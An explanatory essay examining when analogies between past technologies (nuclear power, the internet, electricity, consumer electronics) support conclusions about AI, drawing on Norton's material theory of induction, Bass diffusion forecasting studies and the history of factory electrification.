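# What past technologies can tell us about advanced AI, and the facts such inferences depend on

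## When does a fact about one technology tell us anything about another?

People often argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with electricity, steam power, nuclear technology, the internet, genetic engineering, pathogens or computer worms. They conclude from such comparisons, for example, that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, or that an international agency could inspect its development. Philosophers have studied this form of reasoning, called argument by analogy, since Aristotle. The case whose history we know is called the source, and the case we want to learn about, here AI, is called the target.

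Most of these arguments now concern AI models like the ones behind chatbots. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by training it on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone may download these open-weight models. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which researchers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A plain chatbot answers and waits for the next message, while an AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's autonomy is how much it does between human decisions, so one that works on a software project overnight has more autonomy than one that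 asks permission before every purchase.

### The comparisons in circulation

Scholars of AI governance have drawn on nuclear history especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from that history, found by searching academic databases and the web. Some examine the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, along with the failed attempts at international control that followed. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence. Many discuss treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a newer group looks to the safety and liability rules for nuclear power plants. "The nuclear analogy" therefore covers dozens of separate inferences, and evidence for one may not support another. The fact that wartime secrets leaked, for example, is not evidence that reactor liability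 law would suit AI companies.

The studies in Hatz's review tend to justify comparing AI with nuclear technology by citing the same few similarities: both could transform societies, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, matter to military strategy, and are dual-use, meaning that they can serve beneficial or harmful ends. The studies also often cite the same differences. AI is software, it changes faster, private firms rather than states lead its development, outsiders can hardly verify what a developer is doing, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

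In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) widened the set of source technologies to four and described each by the characteristics that matter most for governing it.

| Source | Risky for safety or security | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical assets that authorities can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
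| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A fact about a past technology may hold only for a certain period. The row on genetic engineering, for example, has a "No" for dual use that looks odd today. Vermeer explains that the entry describes biotechnology policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, and that both the technology and the perceived threats have changed since.

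For Vermeer, which of the four technologies is the best guide depends on AI's risks, costs and physical requirements. If AI threatens broad harm, is expensive to acquire and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the internet is the better guide, because the US government paid for early development and then left standards to open, largely private technical bodies. If AI is cheap to develop but dangerous, Vermeer points to genetic engineering, where researchers and trusted scientific academies built rules around shared norms. Encryption serves mainly as a warning, because the United States restricted exports of strong encryption for some two decades, yet motivated users obtained it anyway and American software firms lost market share.

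Other writers draw on several technologies at once. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses nuclear technology to think about catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution for productivity and upheaval in work, and personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for patterns of adoption, and argues that the three comparisons are complementary. Legal comparisons have been harder to combine. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), lawmakers variously see AI as a tool subject to product liability, as infrastructure that needs safety regulation, or as an intermediary like an online platform, and these views lead to incompatible legal frameworks.

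### Bismuth, wax and the facts behind an inference

We can't work out which row of Vermeer's comparison AI belongs in by counting shared characteristics, because only some characteristics matter to a given conclusion. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, explains what makes the difference in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He starts with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry books rely on the bismuth inference without comment after measurements on a few samples, but the wax inference is fragile.

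Both inferences go from "some" to "all", so Norton looks to chemistry to explain the difference. Samples of one element generally agree in their physical properties, and this fact supports the inference about bismuth. No corresponding fact exists for wax, because "wax" is a common name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The generalization about elements has exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. Norton summarizes his general view as "All induction is local". He means that particular facts support particular inferences, within the range of cases where those facts hold, and that no universal template separates good inferences from bad.

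The fact that licenses an inference from a sample also may cover only some of the sample's properties. *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021) describes how Marie Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few decigrams of radium. From that small sample, she reported that crystals of radium chloride have the same form as crystals of barium chloride, and Ernest Rutherford soon repeated this as a general truth. They could be confident because chemists already knew that each salt has a characteristic crystal system, a class defined by the lengths and angles of a crystal's axes. That fact doesn't guarantee that every crystal of a salt has the same shape. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but table salt grown in the presence of urea can form octahedra.

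Old logic books gave a simple schema for analogy: if one thing has a property and a second thing resembles it in some respect, the second has the property too. *The Material Theory of Induction* lists cases in which scientists followed this schema, based on strong resemblances, and went wrong. Because heat flows from hotter to colder places much as a fluid does, physicists concluded that heat was a substance whose total quantity never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work. Physicists also posited a medium for light, the ether, because light behaves as a wave, and water waves and sound travel through water and air. The ether lost support after Einstein's theory of relativity. Some logicians also require the shared feature to be causally connected with the inferred one, but that would not have helped, because waves and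 a medium did look causally connected at the time. Only new facts about heat and light exposed the errors.

Norton proposes that a sound analogy rests on a "fact of analogy", something true of both source and target that makes it reasonable to carry a particular conclusion from one to the other. A plainer name for this is a warranting fact. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains from spots of light that appeared ahead of the advancing sunrise. The warranting fact was that the Moon's dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. If the Moon has radius R, and sunlight grazing the surface at the edge of daylight travels a distance d to reach a lit peak, the peak's height is √(R² + d²) − R. Galileo put the highest at about four miles. The Earth was little more than a convenient comparison. Norton remarks that a head turning in lantern light, with the tip of the nose lit first,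 would have served as well.

### How far a warranting fact reaches

Engineers have measured the limits of an analogy between friction and heat transfer. Suppose a fluid of density ρ flows at mean speed v through a tube of length L and diameter D. Friction at the wall takes momentum out of the fluid, causing a pressure drop ΔP along the tube. If the fluid is hotter than the wall, it also loses heat. The Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds, is the claim that a single mechanism carries both the momentum and the heat.

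To test the claim, assume that the flow of either quantity into each unit of wall equals a coefficient K times the difference between its concentration in the fluid and at the wall. For heat, K works out as h/(ρC), where C is the fluid's heat capacity and h is the heat that crosses each unit of wall per second for each degree of temperature difference. For momentum, the concentration is ρv in the fluid and zero at the wall. The pressure force, ΔP × πD²/4, acts against a wall of area πDL, which makes K equal to ΔP·D/(4Lρv). Engineers prefer two dimensionless numbers, the friction factor f = (D/L)·ΔP/(½ρv²) and the Stanton number St = h/(ρCv). Substituting them turns the momentum coefficient into fv/8 and the heat coefficient into St·v. If one mechanism carries both quantities, the coefficients are equal, and

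f/8 = St.

The equation is useful because pressure is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard. It holds only roughly, and only for gases in turbulent flow, where eddies carry both momentum and heat from the middle of the tube to the wall. It fails for liquids and for laminar flow, in which the fluid slides along in smooth layers. Engineers found these limits by measuring both sides of the equation, not by judging how similar friction and heat are. The conditions under which a warranting fact holds are its domain, and an inference that relies on the fact has no support outside that domain, however well it works inside.

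In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, an analogy that supported one conclusion and failed on another. Surface tension holds a drop together, so they gave the nucleus an energy proportional to its surface area, which grows as A^(2/3), where A is the number of protons and neutrons. The electric repulsion between the Z protons works against this. Comparing the two effects shows that a nucleus is stable against splitting only if Z²/A is below about 42.2. For uranium-238, which has 92 protons, Z²/A is roughly 35.5, close enough to the limit that fission is no surprise. But when John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf used the same model to calculate the energy levels of nuclei, the levels were too far apart to match observation. Nuclei resemble drops in the properties that determine the fission limit, but apparently not in all the properties that determine the energy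 levels.

### Four questions for any analogy with AI

These cases suggest how to examine an argument that starts from an older technology. The liquid drop is a reason to pin down the conclusion before judging the comparison, and bismuth and wax are a reason to look for a fact behind the resemblance. Reynolds's equation adds the matter of range. Light, which turned out to lie outside what was true of sound and water waves, is a reason to check the target itself. In order:

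1. What conclusion does the argument carry over from the source to AI?
2. Which warranting fact, true of both, would make that reasonable?
3. In what domain does the fact hold?
4. Does AI lie in that domain?

Governments could leave the internet's standards to open technical communities, but it does not follow that they can do the same with AI systems that could do grave harm. On Vermeer's account, the approach worked for the internet because of two facts: the early network posed no overt risk to human safety or national security, and its builders shared a culture of open collaboration. Both were true in the internet's formative decades, and worries about attacks on critical infrastructure came much later. AI has drawn warnings of danger from its beginnings, and rival developers may not share one another's norms. The inference from the internet may well hold for AI systems that could not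 do grave harm.

The same source offers firmer support for a different conclusion. Vermeer notes that governments gained some control over the internet by acting on the equipment that carries it. They could do this because digital goods run on physical machines. AI models do too, but that alone doesn't settle whether chips could serve the role in AI control that fissile material serves in nuclear control.

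The fourth question is hard because "AI", like "wax", names many different things, whereas "bismuth" names a single substance. Vermeer treats every technology in the comparison, AI included, as a family of devices, systems and know-how. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not an open-weight model on thousands of private computers, so an argument about recalling a faulty product may apply to the first and not the second. Many inferences from older technologies also assume that a technology does nothing until somebody uses it, which is closer to true of a chatbot than of a highly autonomous agent. An argument therefore has to say which AI systems it is about, and as of when.

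Often nobody has yet established the fact that would warrant an inference. The material theory allows for this. Norton (2025), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, a draft chapter with the same title as the earlier book, describes scientists who adopt a hypothesis without evidence so that inquiry can continue. They take on what Norton calls an inductive debt, which means they must either find independent support for the hypothesis or drop it along with everything they derived from it. Aristotle's four elements, for example, rested on the assumption that compounds inherit their properties from their elements, which went unsupported for about two thousand years. Much reasoning about AI also relies on hypotheses that still lack independent support. This is legitimate as long as the person making the argument says which hypotheses those are.

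### What analogies do besides predict

Hatz finds that the 43 studies also use nuclear history in three ways that don't involve transferring a result, and argues that critics overlook these uses when they dismiss the comparison because the domains differ. The first is as a source of concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which rival powers hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The second is as a source of warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the postwar American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Hatz reports the lesson that rivals will not accept AI agreements that fix one country's lead. The third is to widen the range of policies that people take seriously, since Niels Bohr seriously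 proposed international control of the atom to Churchill and Roosevelt.

Hatz is right that these uses need less similarity, but I would treat warnings differently from the other two. A warning makes a claim about how AI will turn out, while a new concept or a reminder that statesmen once considered something drastic does not. Toby Ord, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. That argument works only if key ideas in AI would leak about as fast under comparable security. Hatz's other kind of warning, that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, comes from asking the four questions and answering no to the last. Both kinds also share a weakness that Hatz reports from the historians, since there has been only one nuclear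 age and nobody can rerun it to see which of its features mattered.

### Comparing properties instead of whole technologies

In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) object to "gestalt analogies", which liken AI to something like the printing press without saying in what respect. They want each comparison to specify a site (the area of human practice where the technology intervenes), a governing logic (the principle by which it organises things there) and a mechanism (the technical means that puts the logic to work). The site matters because one technology can have different effects in different areas of practice. The telegraph made news dispatches faster and plainer, and in commodity markets it helped create modern financial speculation.

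The main example is finding information. A book's index, a library's card catalogue and Google's PageRank use different mechanisms but share a logic, in that each points to a source the reader can consult. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, generates an answer from patterns spread across its training data without pointing to a source. An inference from search engines to chatbots based on the fact that both help people find things relies on a shared site but overlooks this difference in logic.

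Qadri and colleagues divide a technology's consequences into structural ones, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on choices and institutions. The printing press produced thousands of identical copies because of how it worked, but its role in splitting the Catholic Church also depended on translators working in everyday languages and on local princes who protected the reformers. On this view, the blurring of sources in a language model's answers is structural, and adding citations afterwards only partly repairs it.

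The paper is conceptual, with two worked cases, both about knowledge and culture, and it does not test whether its method improves predictions. Still, it clarifies the second of the four questions. A fact about a mechanism can justify an inference wherever the mechanism recurs, whereas a fact about institutions does so only where similar institutions exist. The paper acknowledges that people can dispute which kind a given fact is. For example, nobody can audit a large model the way a reader can check a signed encyclopedia entry. That may follow from training on so much data, or from developers' choices not to publish the data and not to invest in tools for inspecting models.

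## How accurate have forecasts drawn from earlier technologies been?

An analogy can look well supported and still lead to a wrong prediction, so this section looks at cases in which people reasoned from older technologies and later learned the outcome. Marketing research has many such cases. A manufacturer must plan factories and advertising before it has sold any units of a new product, and one common way to do so is to assume that the product will catch on much as an earlier one did. The manufacturer wants to predict the product's diffusion, meaning the spread of its use. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a widely used model of diffusion in 1969.

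### The Bass model and borrowed parameters

Let F be the share of a product's eventual adopters who have adopted it by time t. In the Bass model,

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which they do so. The constant p measures the effect of advertising, news and other outside influences. The term qF grows as the product spreads, because owners recommend it to others or make it more useful to them, and q measures the strength of that effect. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the number of owners grows, and slows again when few people are left to adopt, which gives an S-shaped curve.

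Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, apply the model to electric cars in Germany and give its solution as

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

New adoptions therefore peak when F reaches ½ − p/(2q), a little under half, which happens at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, with time in years. New adoptions peak after ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years. If q is 0.6 instead, they peak after ln(20)/0.63, or about 4.8 years. Five years after launch, the product has reached 33% of its eventual adopters in the first case and 52% in the second. A forecaster can therefore move the predicted peak by well over a year just by taking q from a different older product, with no new information about the product being forecast.

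Forecasters borrow these numbers because they have no sales data to fit before launch and little soon after it. Maier and Scherer warn that estimates remain unreliable while only a few observations exist. Using data on twelve innovations and simulations, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) showed in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that a standard way of fitting the model gives biased values of p and q, which shift systematically as more years of data are added. The model also doesn't determine the number of eventual adopters, which forecasters usually get from surveys of buyers, population data or managers' judgment.

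*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), a review of the field, describes how Bass and several colleagues used the approach in the 1990s to forecast subscriptions to satellite television. They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like sales of colour television in the 1960s or subscriptions to cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The results were promising, but only five later observations were available to check the forecast.

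### Testing the method on consumer electronics

*The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports a much larger test, based on a trade association's US sales figures for 97 electronic goods. The researchers used products launched before 1995 as possible precedents, estimating their p and q only from sales up to 1995. Later products were the targets. After dropping goods with too few figures or with sales that no sensible Bass curve could fit, they had 23 precedents, including video recorders, fax machines and cordless telephones, and 21 targets, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones.

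For each target, they forecast sales year by year and compared the forecasts with 210 actual annual figures. They measured error as the average yearly miss, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales. An error of 50% means the forecast for a typical year was off by half of an average year's sales.

| Where p and q came from | Average error | Without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
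| The target's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| The single best precedent, identified afterwards | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 23 precedents | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Average of the five most similar precedents | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The most similar precedent | 64.9% | 60.5% |
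| One precedent picked at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Published averages for electronics, first set | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Published averages for electronics, second set | 103.1% | 89.7% |

No forecaster could have achieved the errors in the top two rows, since they rely on knowing the outcome. The Bass curve describes these products fairly well, but even choosing the best precedent for each product would have doubled the error, and realistic choices nearly doubled it again. For smartphones, a Bass curve fitted to the first seven years of sales missed by only 2.1%, though a curve with three adjustable numbers can easily follow seven points. The best of the 23 precedents missed by 45.1%. The forecasts also had an advantage over real ones, because Goodwin and colleagues took each target's market size from its later sales.

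Surprisingly, the most similar precedent did not forecast significantly better than one drawn at random. The researchers judged similarity on 13 characteristics, such as portability, launch date, whether people would replace the product within five years, and how many days an average earner had to work to buy one. Averaging several randomly drawn precedents did reduce the expected error, with most of the gain coming by the fifth or sixth. A single product's history reflects circumstances peculiar to it, and these partly cancel out in an average.

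### Why similar products diffused differently

One cause was that q rose over time. The newer products tended to have higher values of q than a forecaster in 1995 could reasonably have guessed, and the regression method underestimated q by 0.26 on average. Short sales histories inflate estimates of q, but Goodwin and colleagues concluded that q had risen by 0.485 between the two groups regardless of the length of the record. Their fitted equation implies a smaller rise, of about 0.28, for a product with ten years of data, but even that exceeds the gap between 0.38 and 0.6 in the example above. The internet may have strengthened word of mouth, or rapidly falling prices may have sped up sales, but the data could not separate these explanations.

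Old precedents have complete histories but come from markets that may no longer exist, while recent ones come from markets like today's but have records too short for reliable estimates. A record that begins some years after a product's launch can also make the time to peak sales look much shorter than it was.

Another cause was that product categories were poor guides. Goodwin and colleagues analysed published estimates of p and q for 54 products launched between 1815 and 1991, in groups including agricultural equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After they adjusted for launch date, market size and the length of the record, p and q did not differ significantly between the groups. Products in the same group could differ as much as products in different groups.

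In the terms of Norton's material theory, "consumer electronics" is more like wax than bismuth, because how one product in the category spread does not license an inference about how another will. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) examined 213 applications and related the models' parameters not only to the type of innovation but also to the country, the version of the model and the estimation procedure. An imitation coefficient (q) borrowed from an older product may therefore reflect the model and estimation procedure used as well as the product itself.

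### Experts who reason from several cases

Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons or the printing press reason from a case they recall rather than fitting curves. The closest experimental evidence on this kind of reasoning concerns conflicts rather than technologies. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance.

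Others followed a procedure called structured analogies. Each expert listed past cases that resembled the conflict, rated how similar each one was, and noted which of the possible outcomes each case pointed to. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers, so that the expert could not choose whichever case supported a favoured answer at the end. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Collaboration between experts did not make them more accurate.

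Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. This is encouraging, but such experts probably know more about conflicts in general, so asking a less experienced forecaster for a second analogy might not have the same effect.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested a simplified form of structured analogies on a technological project in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave 55 people with some relevant expertise a disguised description of a real European space mission and asked them to forecast how far it would meet its goals. The method beat unaided judgment, and pooling analogies in groups improved accuracy further, contrary to Green and Armstrong's finding on collaboration. However, all the forecasts concerned one mission, so many of them may have been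 right or wrong for the same reason. Litsiou and colleagues also cite a tally of ten comparisons from three studies, compiled by Armstrong and Green, who proposed structured analogies. In those comparisons, the method cut forecast error by 40% on average.

### The precedents that drop out of the record

All these methods depend on which cases people can find. A review by Goodwin and colleagues describes evidence that people choose analogies because they are recent, easy to recall or superficially similar, and that the first ones they think of tend to keep influencing them even after better ones appear. Failed products are also harder to find data for. A product that sold for only two years leaves too short a record to fit a Bass curve, so Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran excluded possible precedents with fewer than five annual figures. They acknowledged that their method favors successful,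 long-lived products, a tendency forecasters call survivor bias.

People who draw lessons about AI from technologies that transformed the economy leave out the promises that came to little, such as the hope in the 1950s that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. Suppose enthusiasts had called a hundred inventions revolutionary and ten had turned out to be so. Studying only those ten could show how long a revolution takes when it happens, but not how often it happens. Any trait the ten shared, such as having been dismissed by prominent sceptics at first, might have been just as common among the other ninety. Even a pessimist who cites the slow spread of electricity is assuming that AI will eventually succeed.

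One remedy is to compare many products, including unpopular ones, and find which properties go with wide use, instead of relying on individual precedents. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) used a 2022 survey in which 678 American adults reported which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned and rated how useful, enjoyable, easy to use and socially approved the ones they knew were. For each technology, a model fitted to the other 64 predicted ownership. The predictions missed by 12.0 percentage points on average, against 14.4 for a model that used only how long each technology had been on the market.

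Ratings from two AI language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the error to 7.1 and 7.5 points. But the models produced their ratings in 2026, after the public record had shown which products caught on, so the human figure is the safer guide to what a forecaster could achieve before launch. The ratings predicted changes in ownership between 2022 and 2025 no better than an assumption of no change, so they have so far helped to predict how widely people will own a product but not how fast ownership will spread. Vartanova and colleagues have also published predictions for the 2027 ownership of eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026, which others will be able to check.

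### From household products to AI

Applying the 50% error from consumer electronics to forecasts about AI would be a mistake, because that is itself an analogy that needs a fact to justify it. The Bass model treats adoption as a one-time, permanent event, and its basic form fixes the number of eventual adopters in advance. AI fits both assumptions badly. A firm where one employee occasionally consults a chatbot and a firm that has handed its bookkeeping to AI agents would both count as adopters, and the number of possible users can grow as the models improve.

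Early figures on AI use may mislead in other ways. Goodwin and colleagues report that sales of really new consumer durables took an average of ten years to take off, and that many products went through a "saddle", in which adoption fell markedly after rapid growth and recovered some years later. A Bass curve reproduces neither pattern. A drop in AI adoption would therefore be weak evidence that the technology had failed, and a long quiet period before a surge would not be unusual. They add that a radical innovation may be so unlikely to follow a path similar to any older product's that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable.

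The advice to average several precedents has some use for AI. Forecasts of its spread will probably differ depending on which earlier technology they are based on, and the size of the differences gives a rough idea of how little any one precedent can tell us. But averaging requires comparable cases, which exist for household electronics and hardly at all for the larger questions about AI. There has been only one nuclear age, for example, so a forecaster cannot average it with similar cases.

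## Does the slow spread of electricity show that AI will spread slowly?

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American manufacturers were probably running machines on it a year later. Yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, and only about half in 1919. People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy often reason from this history. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a good precedent because studying it helped economists understand why computers took so long to bring economic gains.

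The inference from electricity to AI usually rests on two claims about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for a long time and find uses in many industries. The first is that they raise output only after complementary investment in new skills, workflows, buildings and rules. The second is that this investment proceeds at the pace of human organisations. These claims are separate, because AI might need a great deal of complementary investment and still spread fast if firms already own most of the equipment or if the software can do some of the work of integrating itself.

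Calling a technology "general-purpose" doesn't settle either claim. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that economists have applied the label to waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet and even mass production, and worry that the concept may be getting out of hand. The causes of electricity's slow spread are a better guide.

### From one shaft to many motors

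In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the production steps. All the shafting turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

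At first, manufacturers who bought electric motors changed their factories very little. A large motor replaced the engine and turned the same shafts, sometimes driving more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one set of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, used 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. A firm with group drive could switch off an idle department, and typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the savings hardly affected the total.

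The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where belts had blocked them, and put up lighter buildings, since roofs no longer carried heavy shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports of 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. Engineers knew about the main benefit about two decades before it appeared in national statistics, though a few were still defending group drive in 1926.

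Devine's figures, with David and Wright's share for 1919, show how late the gains came.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the next decade. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years and then rose by half. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing.

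### Why it took forty years

Organisations' slowness to rearrange their work was only one cause of the delay. David and Wright attribute much of it to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. The price of electricity also mattered. Devine reports that in the early 1890s large plants could still drive machinery more cheaply with steam. According to David and Wright, electricity rates fell substantially only after 1914–1917, as big regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants. That shift depended on political changes that let utilities escape regulation by town governments and attract investors.

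The labour market also changed. War and legislation ended mass European immigration, which had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914. After 1920, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. At the same time, experienced workers became more valuable in factories that depended on a steady flow of materials. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of these largely independent changes in the labour market and in factories, helped by an investment boom that allowed firms to build new plants.

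AI faces these obstacles to very different degrees. Price is mostly not an obstacle for users, because anyone with a phone can try a new chatbot the day it comes out. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts this with dial-up internet, which people took up gradually as computers became cheaper and websites more numerous. Old equipment is a weaker obstacle than it was in factories. Offices have no shafting to tear out, but many run on old software and procedures, and air traffic control, the newsletter's example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. The need to rearrange work applies most fully to AI. The jump in wages was an accident of timing, and forecasters have no reason to expect another.

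So even if the underlying fact holds for AI, it does not follow that the delay will be forty years. Krugman also argues that two other episodes deserve as much weight as electrification. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology behind it, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. The computer case should caution optimists as well as pessimists, since a long wait for productivity gains does not guarantee that they will be large or lasting.

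### Adoption lags over two centuries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated the lag between the invention of 15 technologies and their adoption in each of 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn, 2010), and the standard deviation in the earlier version was 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%, so the lag depended much more on the technology than on the country.

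Records seldom show when a technology first reached a country, so economists infer the date from the shape of the growth in its use. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, set out the method. In simplified form, the logarithm of a technology's use in a country at time t is

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D),

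where τ is the date of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term contributes β₃/(t − τ − D) to the yearly growth rate. That is 0.2β₃ five years after the technology arrives and only 0.02β₃ after fifty years. A curve that still bends sharply therefore suggests a recent arrival, and a nearly straight one suggests an old one. The constant β₁ raises or lowers the whole curve and reflects how intensively the country uses the technology once it has it.

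Fink and colleagues applied this to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding recent digital and renewable energy technologies to the older data. The average lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a 50-year lag. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags shortened throughout the two centuries they covered, so the trend does not depend only on recent inventions.

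A technology's arrival in a country does not mean that people there use it heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap shows signs of closing for the newest technologies. AI's arrival lag is close to zero in many countries, where people could open ChatGPT in a browser soon after its release. This is unsurprising given the history of shrinking lags, but that history gives little guidance on how soon firms will depend on AI for a large part of their work.

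### Why measured productivity can fall before it rises

Complementary investment also distorts the statistics people use to judge whether a technology is working. When a firm retrains staff, redesigns a process or builds up its data, it produces something valuable, but national accounts mostly leave such intangible investments out of output while still counting the labour that went into them (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021, *The Productivity J-Curve*).

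A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a week. It moves ten of them to redesigning its workflow, so output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. Later the ten return, and the redesigned workflow lets all 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 28% from its low point, although it is only 15% above its starting level. A graph of productivity over time would dip and then climb above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J.

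For a whole economy, the gap between measured and true productivity growth is approximately

measured growth − true growth ≈ a·u − b·i.

Here i is the growth rate of new intangible investment and b is the value of that investment relative to measured output. The accumulated stock of earlier investments grows at rate u and earns income equal to a share a of measured output. Suppose that early on b is 3%, i is 40% a year, a is 1% and u is 20%. Official figures then understate productivity growth by one percentage point a year. Suppose that much later b is 5%, i has slowed to 2%, a is 6% and u is 8%. Official figures now overstate productivity growth by about 0.4 points a year, because they count returns on past investment as gains in general efficiency.

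Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software would have put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 about 15.9% above the official figure. Because the correction is so large, flat productivity statistics are weak evidence against AI. They are also weak evidence for it, since a technology that never pays off would produce the same dip in measured productivity if firms spent just as much on retraining and reorganising and got nothing back. The J-curve can't be used to distinguish such a technology from one that will pay off until productivity turns up, or to predict how long the dip will last.

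### How far AI had spread by 2026

OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their work they did with it. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* cites estimates from August 2024 that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who ran the survey, later put the share of work hours at 5.7% in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. This estimate may not be strictly comparable with the earlier range, but with the same 25% gain per assisted hour, it would mean a productivity gain of about 1.4% if workers turned all the time they saved into output.

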